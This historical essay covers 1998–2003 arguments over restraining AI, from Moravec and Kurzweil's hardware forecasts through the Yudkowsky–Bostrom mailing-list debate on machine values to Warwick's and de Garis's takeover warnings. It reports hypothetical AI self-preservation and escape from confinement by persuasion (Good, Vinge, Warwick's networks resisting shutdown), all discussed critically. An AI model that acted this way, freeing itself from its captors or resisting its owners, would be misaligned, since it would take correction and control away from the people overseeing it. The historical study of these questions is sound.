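# Early calls to restrain artificial intelligence, 1998 to 2003, and how they were received

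## What people expected of AI in the late 1990s

Between 1998 and 2003 a small number of technologists, scientists and writers argued in public about whether people should build machines more intelligent than themselves. Some wanted to stop the research or regulate it by law. Others thought humanity needed such machines soon and that delay was the greater danger. The debate took place on internet mailing lists, in popular books and in a widely read magazine essay, and it reached the US Congress in 2003.

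In the late 1990s, nobody had a working design for a machine as intelligent as a person. People argued about such machines because the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast that cheap computers would match the processing power of the human brain around the 2020s.

### What machines could do

The public landmark in AI was the six-game chess match in May 1997 in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. In the second, he won the opening game, lost the next, drew three and resigned the last early. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on 256 special-purpose chips and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), Kasparov saw an "alien intelligence" in its play and at times suspected that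 people were secretly helping it. Its developers claimed no intelligence for it, only a large store of openings and endgames, scoring rules tuned with grandmasters, and speed.

Elsewhere progress was real but limited to specific tasks. Dictation programs could transcribe continuous speech, the US Post Office used handwriting readers to sort mail, and Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vehicles followed roads on long trips. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

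Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was mostly confident, but it listed things that computers still could not do: describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film, tie a pair of shoelaces, and recognise humour. He thought computers were just becoming able to tell a dog from a cat. Moravec considered a robot of the time mentally equal to a housefly. He also admitted that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

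### Two forecasts of human-level hardware

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and he started from a piece of the nervous system that he knew how to imitate. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. That gives

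1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied again and arrived at 100 million MIPS for the whole of human performance.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful. Moravec therefore focused on when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS. If that doubled every year, it would pass 100 million MIPS, the brain's equivalent, in 2016. Moravec allowed more time and wrote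 that the machines would appear in the 2020s.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to search as many positions as Deep Blue, which is one thirtieth of his figure for a brain. If Kasparov's brain played chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, the near-equality of the two players fits the retina calculation. This is weak support, because Moravec had no measurement of that efficiency. He took the ratio that his estimate required and called it plausible.

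Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations a second. By his account, $2,000 worth of chips designed for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) performed about 2 billion connection calculations a second in 1997. He assumed that this capacity would double every twelve months. After 23 doublings, it would be about 8 million times greater, roughly matching the brain in 2020. He estimated that a conventional $1,000 personal computer, which is less suited to the task, would reach that level in 2025. Projecting further, he expected a personal computer to have the power of a trillion human brains by 2060.

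Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is 200 times Moravec's, yet their dates nearly agree, because with computer power doubling every year, a factor of 200 adds less than eight years. The journal that published Moravec's article also published replies, including those of Hanson and Sandberg (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, objected that the retina is highly specialised and a poor sample of the brain. He made his own estimate from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, assuming about 100 million columns of cells, 10^14 links among them and 100 signals a second on each link. His total of 10^10 MIPS is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but at the same rate of doubling it delays the date by less than seven years. Moravec answered that counting signals is a poor way to measure useful computation, since the same number of switching events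 can do very different amounts of work.

### From fast hardware to intelligence

Sandberg disputed the number, while the economist Robin Hanson challenged the assumption behind it, that AI improves as fast as the computers available to AI researchers.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, his online summary of that chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec claimed that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. His evidence was the history of AI research. In the early 1960s a few AI laboratories had the use of very expensive computers. Budgets then shrank and had to be shared among more and more groups as computers grew cheaper, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. After 1990 it doubled yearly, and machines suddenly began to read text and recognise speech. On this account, AI had stood still for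 thirty years because it lacked computing power.

Hanson pointed out that the successes on Moravec's list (chess, image analysis, speech, handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed limited progress there. These researchers had chosen problems that they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster chips to supply it. He also noted the awkward implication that, if computing power per researcher was what counted, a funder should dismiss nearly all researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

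Moravec answered the challenge with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when the workstations became fast enough. Ten researchers, each with a $10-million-a-year machine, would have the necessary computing power in year 14. But he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This was a real concession, because it made progress depend on human labour as well as computing power, and no curve described how that labour would grow. Hanson replied that the model still did not account for how many trials the job would take. The thirty-year stall Moravec described fits both explanations about equally well.

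Moravec allowed time for software to develop after he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, *Robot* predicted that human levels of intelligence would be within reach by 2040. The summary line of his article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Both dates were well after he expected the hardware to arrive. In the intervening years, he expected a commercial robot industry to repeat the evolution of the nervous system from the bottom up.

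Kurzweil said explicitly that computing capacity alone would not produce a mind, and he proposed two ways to develop the software. One was to scan a human brain and copy its circuits. The other was to train large neural networks until they could read, and then have them read everything. He gave no calculation for either comparable to the one he gave for hardware, and in a later talk, Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part. Readers who remembered only "2020" came away with a firmer prediction than his argument supported.

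Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec wanted AI development to stop. In an invented dialogue in Kurzweil's book, a reader named Molly suggests that perhaps people should give up creating such technology. Kurzweil answers that they cannot, because stopping would mean ending economic competition and the quest for knowledge. Moravec had argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that humanity should develop them quickly anyway, because only a large and capable culture could survive the viruses and asteroids that would eventually arrive.

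### Superintelligence, the singularity and nanotechnology

Both forecasts assumed that AI would keep improving after it reached human level. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used *singularity* to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that people can no longer predict what will happen, and most of this debate used the word in his sense. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used it more broadly, for technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history.

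Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the mechanism behind the idea to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would follow. Good also saw the control problem. In 1970 he warned that people could not simply plan to cut the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. Vinge added in 1993 that confining a superintelligence would fail for a similar reason, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them helpful advice that set it free.

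By 2000, people on the mailing lists had their own terms for this process. A *seed AI* is a program able to improve its own design, and a *hard takeoff* is the very fast rise to superintelligence that some people expected from one. The speed mattered for policy because governments could watch and respond to a rise that took decades, but any safeguard against one that took days had to be in place beforehand.

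*Molecular nanotechnology* is a proposed way of building products atom by atom using molecular machines, some of which could copy themselves. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which also described a possible disaster called *grey goo*, in which self-copying machines escape control and consume the living world. Nobody had built such a machine by 2000.

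People discussed AI and nanotechnology together partly because progress in each seemed likely to speed up the other. They expected molecular parts to provide enormous computing power. Moravec mentioned single-molecule switches that might pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, although he thought humanlike robots would come without them. A superintelligence, in turn, seemed the obvious designer for molecular machines that were too difficult for humans to design. Both technologies also raised the fear of a product that multiplies or improves itself after its makers have lost control of it. Largely the same people followed both subjects, so an argument about banning one soon became an argument about banning both.

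### Who took part

Most AI researchers stayed out of the debate. They worked on speech, vision, planning and search, and if Moravec's account of their scoffing is a guide, most thought the question would not arise for centuries. Moravec, who held a university post, was himself an exception.

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, supplied much of the detailed argument. The *Journal of Transhumanism* published Moravec's article in March 1998. Their liveliest forum was the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement wary of government. The list opened in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that its members later developed in print. A more specialised list, SL4, dealt with superintelligence and the singularity. It had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which three people founded in 2000 to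 build a safe self-improving AI.

The main advocates of nanotechnology were Drexler and others associated with the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded in 1986. They had spent more than a decade considering how to develop a technology they both wanted and feared, and they entered the debate with partly developed proposals.

The technology press gave Kurzweil a mixed reception at the height of the dot-com boom, when large claims about computers raised share prices. The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, told readers to take his predictions very seriously, but misprinted his estimate of the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations a second, a million times lower than his actual figure. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, found some of the predictions bizarre. The debate reached its largest audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published an essay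 by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had been alarmed by a meeting with Kurzweil.

### Kinds of restraint, and the Asilomar precedent

Writers of the period often failed to distinguish between four responses to a dangerous technology. *Relinquishment*, Joy's word, means giving up research that one judges too dangerous, including the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, with no plan to resume. The idea dates back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters. A *moratorium* is a halt for a time or until stated conditions are met. *Regulation* lets the work continue under rules that a government enforces. *Voluntary guidelines* may contain the same rules, but nobody can compel a laboratory to follow them. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. For example, the claim that no government could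 police a worldwide ban is a weak objection to a safety code for firms that want one.

People most readily cited a precedent from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain of these experiments until they understood the hazards better. Most laboratories complied. In February 1975 some 140 people, mainly biologists but also lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the voluntary moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them, and a few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. In 1976 the US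 National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded but not private companies. None of these steps amounted to relinquishment. The biologists could also name the experiments that worried them, which nobody in 1998 could do for superintelligence.

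## The 1998 mailing-list argument over hurrying superintelligence

In the second half of 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about how quickly superintelligence would arrive, whether it would treat people well and how hard anyone should push for it. The central exchange was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 19-year-old American programmer who later co-founded SIAI, and Nick Bostrom, a 25-year-old Swedish philosopher at the London School of Economics. Both wanted superintelligence, but Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible and thought people should leave its morality to the machine. Bostrom thought its makers had to give it good values, and that a short delay could be worthwhile if it made people more likely to survive.

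### The September discussion of Vinge's singularity

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea, so he organised a debate about Vernor Vinge's version of it. Hanson reported in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and that thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, Moravec, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of them commented. Most of the thirteen who did were science-fiction writers or transhumanists.

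One dispute was about whether faster processors speed up progress. In an exchange of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson took Vinge to mean that they do, whether the processors are brains or computers, and offered two counterexamples. Over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, progress had accelerated greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the pace of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power to show an effect. Once they supplied most of it, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow as fast as computing power did. Hanson replied that this ability would then double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

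Yudkowsky had published a calculation with a more extreme result. Suppose that computers as capable as human engineers take over the design of computers, and that they need two years of thinking to double computer speed. The next doubling also takes two years of thinking, but the engineers now run twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

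after which computing power would be infinite. Hanson pointed out that humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time that hardware took to double, and that nobody would expect twice as many computer researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood and said he had meant it as an illustration of feedback. But he thought the real process would be faster, because the calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Given a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, he believed he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. His stated reason for believing this was that he personally thought he could do it.

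By Vinge's account, commentators most often criticised his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He thought people would understand them about as well as goldfish understand people. Finney objected that even a butterfly, which understands nothing about humans, correctly avoids them as large animals. Bostrom thought Vinge's view was dangerous in practice, because people who believed they could know nothing about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. He expected a superintelligence to keep whatever basic values its makers gave it. He thought its sole purpose could be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and his only doubt was why anyone would build it.

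Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that he did not know whether it would improve humans or take them apart for their atoms. He thought the singularity was good and happened to every civilisation that did not destroy itself first. Vinge admitted that he found this view appealing but distrusted its appeal, because many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable.

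The debate did not settle the question of speed. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before. Finney and colleagues recorded that he considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome and no singularity at all the second most likely, since people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the discussion, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

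### Yudkowsky's case for leaving morality to the machine

On 2 December Yudkowsky told the list that he had derived his highest goal, bringing about the singularity, from a short chain of pure logic. Another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked to see it. The chain that Yudkowsky sent back starts with no values at all. Either at least one goal has value, he reasoned, or none has. If none has, every choice is equally good, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another. Write p for the probability that something has value. The expected difference between two actions, A and B, is then

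p × (value of A − value of B) + (1 − p) × 0.

As long as p is above zero, its size affects how much better one action is than another, but not which action is better. A person can therefore act as though something certainly has value.

He argued that a superintelligence could find out what is valuable and would then act on the answer. He concluded that creating one is worthwhile whatever turns out to be valuable.

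The chain depended on two assumptions. The first was that moral questions have real answers, which do not depend on who is asking or what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky defended this by saying that if no such answers exist, nobody can truly be wrong, so he was free to act as if they did. The second was that nobody yet knows the answers.

Yudkowsky predicted that a superintelligence would be moral, but not that people would survive it. In *Re: Singularity of another kind* (1998), he wrote that exterminating humanity might be ethically correct, and that he would defer to a superintelligence on the question even if he knew that people would die as a result. He added that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone himself. Assuming that life has meaning, he was 98 per cent sure that the singularity was a good thing, but only 40 per cent sure that human awareness was.

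### Bostrom's objections

In *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, posted on 4 December, Bostrom (1998) first disputed the assumption that nobody knows any moral answers. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that people could know many simple moral truths without having a complete and certain morality. One such truth might be that people now alive should have the chance to live through the singularity, in which case its timing would matter. If postponing it by one year would dramatically improve everyone's chance of survival, he wrote, the right thing to do would be to wait.

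Yudkowsky (1998) replied in the same thread within hours. He agreed that his argument would collapse if someone already knew the objective morality, but the most he would say was that torture was, with at least 90 per cent probability, not right. His main answer was that if human survival truly mattered, a superintelligence would recognise this and act on it, so people did not need to arrange it in advance. He accepted that there would be a real problem if superintelligences turned out not to follow morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

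Bostrom answered that knowing what is good differs from wanting to do it. In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, he pointed to very intelligent humans who are also very wicked. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but argued that its motives would determine whether it acted on that knowledge. He therefore thought its makers should give it strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

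This objection defeats the argument as Yudkowsky stated it. His argument needs a superintelligence that pursues what is valuable, and in his summary he supported that step only by saying he could not see anything else for a superintelligence to do. But it could make park benches, and a machine built for that purpose might understand morality perfectly well and go on making them. Greater intelligence would make it better at reaching its goal without giving it a reason to change the goal. Assuming that moral questions have real answers does not help, since a person or machine can know a moral truth and not care about it. Yudkowsky's defence of that assumption was also weak. If there are no real moral answers, his wish to act as though there were gives other people, who may prefer to stay alive, no reason to do the same. Yudkowsky (2004) later called his belief in the inevitable benevolence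 of superintelligence mistaken.

Yudkowsky's objections to Bostrom's alternative were stronger. Programmers who told a machine to value human survival would have to define "human", and he imagined a definition so rigid that the machine kept people alive forever, forbade them to change and left them screaming. Errors in the starting values might cancel out as the machine developed, but they might also grow. He gave imposed values a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise rather than extermination. He wanted programmers to tell the machine to look for correct answers without giving it any. In September he had argued that this design was also safer, because a machine whose goals rested entirely on reasoning would lose them and stop if its reasoning went wrong, while a machine with imposed goals would carry on. But his design has the same difficulty as Bostrom's, because an instruction to find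 and obey the correct morality is also a goal that programmers would have to define and make the machine care about.

On 7 December Bostrom (1998) proposed that people define a moral system that placed great value on their survival and gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the exact wording mattered less than Yudkowsky feared, since a superintelligence would understand how its makers meant the rules to apply. As a safeguard, he suggested a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule other rules by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, in coarser words, that humanity might be finished.

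Yudkowsky also thought it would be immoral to make sure that a superintelligence was kind to humans. Bostrom replied that people should do it even if it were slightly immoral, because they wanted to survive. He said the universe had enough resources to spare for a few humans who declined to *upload* (copy their minds into computers). He also argued that Yudkowsky's uncertainty about the value of human life was a reason to protect it. If human life did have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be a moral catastrophe, so protecting humans was a sensible insurance policy.

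Other members doubted that anyone could control such a machine. John Clark argued that nobody could outwit a mind vastly more intelligent than their own by hardwiring its actions. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, answered that its makers should choose its values so that it would not want to hurt people, just as a society in which nobody wanted to commit crimes would need no police. The following February, Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Posthuman mind control*, defended giving the machine an explicit desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended. Billy Brown, another regular on the list, objected that, at least for minds near the human level, moral principles do not determine what their holder will do. Bostrom's plan avoided the error in Yudkowsky's argument, but he had no method for putting the desired motive into a machine. He told Yudkowsky that he hoped to use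 the Christmas holiday to write a paper on control; his best-known papers on the dangers of superintelligence came some years later.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. But he was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out.

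Paul Hughes, another member, had asked Yudkowsky why a slower path was not feasible. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that as technology advances, people need fewer resources to create a superintelligence or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. He argued that an agreement to go slowly would have to hold against people with excellent motives to cheat. A small group might try to prevent cheating by developing nanotechnology first and keeping it to themselves, but the work would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Slowing down would also remove none of the dangers, and it would give a world that already had nuclear weapons more time to blow itself up.

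When Brown asked why anyone should build a seed AI, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the main purpose was to beat the nanotechnologists. If nuclear war did not kill everyone first, he expected grey goo to do it a few years later. He said he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein, then the ruler of Iraq, instead of Zyvex, an American company trying to develop it.

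Brown, who considered a seed AI extremely dangerous, suggested building a more limited program that would have a single goal and stop running once it achieved it. The program would lack full self-awareness, and it could write and modify other programs but could not rewrite itself while running. He thought people could build such a tool much sooner than a seed AI and use it to enhance human intelligence before an AI took over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the features Brown wanted to remove were too central to useful intelligence. He said that EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best, would collapse without the ability to watch and improve itself. He also expected human enhancement to be slow, because the procedures would probably have to start in infancy, and each round would take about ten years.

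In a March 1999 message, quoted by list member den Otter (1999) in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for a seed AI reaching superintelligence, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, and the earliest date for such a war was 2003. The war came first on either pair of dates, so any delay to AI looked dangerous. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. In a passage quoted by Brown (1999), he put the chance that superintelligences would treat people well at 50 per cent, but said this offered about ten times as much hope as all other happy outcomes combined. The two figures imply that he saw at most a 60 per cent chance (0.3 ÷ 0.5) of superintelligence arriving before disaster.

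Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended on these estimates. If nanotechnological weapons were decades away, spending a few years on a machine's values would do little harm, and nobody had fought a war with such weapons by 2015. In December Bostrom had already said that the right timing would depend on circumstances such as the state of nanotechnology, although he accepted that sooner might be a good rule of thumb. Yudkowsky replied that circumstances could change how much harm a delay did but could never make it beneficial, because with the world at stake it was always better to be smart than stupid. That holds only if the new intelligence cares about the people whose world is at stake, which Bostrom doubted.

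### Billy Brown's confidence in a good outcome

Brown did not share Yudkowsky's sense of emergency. In *RE: Paths to Uploading*, written in January 1999, Brown (1999) argued that a runaway AI was neither inevitable nor the most likely outcome. His conditions for one included that computers much faster than the human mind existed before anyone wrote a program as good at programming as a human, and that such a program arrived before human enhancement was well under way. The first condition gave a different reason to start early, since a program on slower hardware would have less room to advance quickly. By March, Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early seed AI.

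Brown also saw little chance that the singularity would be bad for people, although he had called a seed AI extremely dangerous three months before. He argued that an AI that could become enormously powerful by itself in a short time would move from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he could not see it caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why not. If the machine were even slightly better off with those atoms, everyone could be dead, unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. On this argument, a machine that gave no weight to human life could kill people for a small gain, even if it didn't hate them or badly need the material in their bodies. Brown's confidence therefore depended on the machine having no use for the atoms at all.

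### Calls for delay

In their December exchange, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hughes and Brown debated how hard to push for superintelligence, but did not discuss a halt. Yudkowsky compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck and said that people who tried to slow it would only get run over. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat. Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that the singularity was not inevitable, since one nuclear war could delay it for hundreds of years, but insisted that trying to slow progress would "get us all killed". Bostrom's hypothetical year of waiting was the closest any of the four came to a moratorium.

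Den Otter (1999) went further on 25 March, writing in another message in the same thread that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could "transcend himself", meaning become superintelligent too. Michael Lorrey replied that this was not practical, because the first uploads would be expensive. In July, in *Re: IA vs. AI*, den Otter (1999) called it suicidally reckless to build a seed AI and hope it would be benevolent. Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the singularity. Den Otter granted that both courses were extremely risky but thought the singularity could be far more destructive.

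By September den Otter was defending a form of control. *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* (den Otter, 1999) discusses a proposal that people monitor research on conscious AI with extra care and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky objected that rival groups might be so busy sabotaging one another that grey goo or insane superintelligences consumed them all. He also objected that restrictions might mean that Iraq got nanotechnology instead of the United States, or that AI developers had to work in secret, where the public could not supervise them or correct their errors. Den Otter's only answer to the first problem was that he hoped people could somehow prevent it.

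Yudkowsky's second objection is serious against controls that some countries or developers would evade, but much weaker against a team that chooses to spend another year on its own machine's values. In March 2000 he was still worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. He thought people would eventually create AI if humanity survived, but might delay it until a nanotechnological disaster had killed most of the world's population or all life in the solar system.

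## Warnings from Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and Stephen Hawking

While the Extropians argued among themselves, three scientists warned newspaper readers and television audiences that machines might overtake humans. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, and Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, both proposed joining human brains to computers so that people could keep up. Hugo de Garis, an Australian who was trying to build what he called artificial brains, thought this would make matters worse. He predicted a war between people who wanted to build vastly superior machines and people who wanted to forbid them.

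### Warwick's argument

Warwick taught at the University of Reading, where his group built small wheeled robots called the Seven Dwarfs. In March 1997 he published a book for general readers, *March of the Machines*, and a newspaper article that summarised its argument. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people, even if it were not conscious and did not think as humans do.

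Warwick thought an intelligent network might gain physical power through automatic weapons. Without a physical means of acting, it could do little more than run banks and stock markets. But if a country let the network answer an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without waiting for a human decision, it might choose to fire first, particularly if the enemy had such a network too. Its owners could not safely switch it off, because that would leave them defenceless. Warwick thought the internet was already too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off. He expected humans to end up as slaves, perhaps on farms.

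According to *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew's (1999) review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, Warwick expected the threat to come from machines with a goal of self-preservation, which would give them a reason to resist their owners. People might give machines that goal, or it might evolve. Warwick considered trading networks likely candidates because they pursued goals too quickly for humans to check each step.

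Andrew was sympathetic to Warwick but found weaknesses in his argument. Warwick usually equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it true by definition that the more intelligent side wins. He also compared machines, which can expand indefinitely, with a brain that cannot. Andrew thought Warwick should have compared a group of rebel machines with humans aided by loyal machines, which would make a takeover look less likely. This assumes that some capable machines would stay loyal, which Andrew did not show. He concluded that Warwick was "jumping the gun", but accepted that using intelligent machines in wars or depending on them too heavily could be disastrous even without a takeover.

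The dates in Warwick's forecasts ranged from about 2007 to 2100. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) suggested that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he expected computer brains to be at least roughly as powerful as human ones in 20 to 30 years. The Independent reported his forecast that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and that machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. The dates differ partly because the forecasts describe different achievements.

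Warwick cited one of the Dwarfs as evidence that robots could go beyond their programming. It had learned to move around a pen in Reading and then, over the internet, trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same. Warwick himself called the demonstration fairly simple. It showed that robots could learn, but gave little indication of how soon one might plan action against its owners.

### From a treaty to implants

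Warwick's first recorded remedy was to restrain the machines. According to the publisher's description of his 1997 book, he saw "an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty", but the description gives no terms. The phrase recalls the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

From 1998 Warwick promoted a different answer, which was to connect humans to machines. That August a surgeon put a glass capsule containing a radio transponder into his arm. For nine days the computers in his department could track him, and they opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him as he passed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin*, he linked the implant to a school of thought about how humans could keep up with machines. He told Salon that intelligent machines would have to be connected to the human brain and that "it's a race against time". By December 2000 he had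 published another book, *QI*. Reviewing it in Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), Sian Griffiths summarised its message as that people's only hope was to turn themselves into cyborgs, part human and part machine.

Warwick's second implant, in 2002, connected the nerves of his forearm to a computer. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes how he closed his fist at Columbia University in New York and a robotic hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away, copied the movement. The Monitor pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket could have replaced the first implant. The second was a much greater technical achievement, but his argument required implants that would increase the power of his mind, and moving a distant hand did not show that a person connected to a computer could think as well as a superior machine.

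### The response of British AI researchers

The British press enjoyed Warwick but also mocked him. Salon quoted the *Guardian*, which called his first implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the *Glasgow Herald*, which described him as publicity-hungry. AI researchers became angrier in December 2000, when the Royal Institution in London had him give its Christmas lectures for children. Michael Faraday began the series in 1825, and Channel 4 was to televise Warwick's lectures.

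Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, attacked the choice of Warwick on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. The committee said that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions and that giving him such influence endangered the public's perception of science. It compared people who used computer science to predict the future to astrologers who use astronomy. It included in this group both Warwick and the mathematician Roger Penrose, who held the opposite view, that computers would never be intelligent.

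The Royal Institution received 28 complaints, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Alan Winter, the institution's director of operations, said that a number of them looked remarkably similar and that a certain sector of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin". He defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator. Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite people about science.

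Neither side addressed the argument for a takeover. Colton wrote that AI researchers avoided predicting the long-term future of their field. The committee could therefore report that most of them disagreed with Warwick, but it offered no forecast of its own. Neither Colton nor Andrew mentioned the treaty.

### De Garis and the war over artilects

De Garis had been writing since 1989 about the political problem of very intelligent machines, which he called *artilects*, short for artificial intellects. His book came out in 2005, but he had already set out its argument in a draft (de Garis, 2001), in *The Artilect War*, and in a short essay published in February 2001.

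In the essay, de Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he expected computers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. He imagined an asteroid-sized computer whose atoms each switched 10^15 times a second, and gave its capacity as 10^55 switches a second, against 10^16 for a human brain. The figures as printed do not multiply out. He gave the asteroid 10^36 atoms, which yields

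10^36 × 10^15 = 10^51 switches a second,

ten thousand times less than his total. The gap between machine and brain would still be enormous, but he conceded that speed and size do not automatically amount to intelligence.

De Garis predicted that humanity would split into *Cosmists*, who would want to build artilects almost as a religious duty, and *Terrans*, who would oppose them. Terrans would reason that nobody could be certain how artilects would treat people, and that the only way to remove the risk was never to build them. If the Cosmists went ahead, Terrans would feel justified in killing millions of them to save billions of people. Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He expected the two sides to go to war in the second half of the twenty-first century, and estimated that billions would die by extending the trend in war deaths to future weapons.

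De Garis's evidence for such a deep split was that audiences at his lectures divided roughly evenly when he asked them to vote. But raising a hand at a lecture commits no one to anything, and the result does not show that half of humanity would risk extinction for artilects, let alone fight for them.

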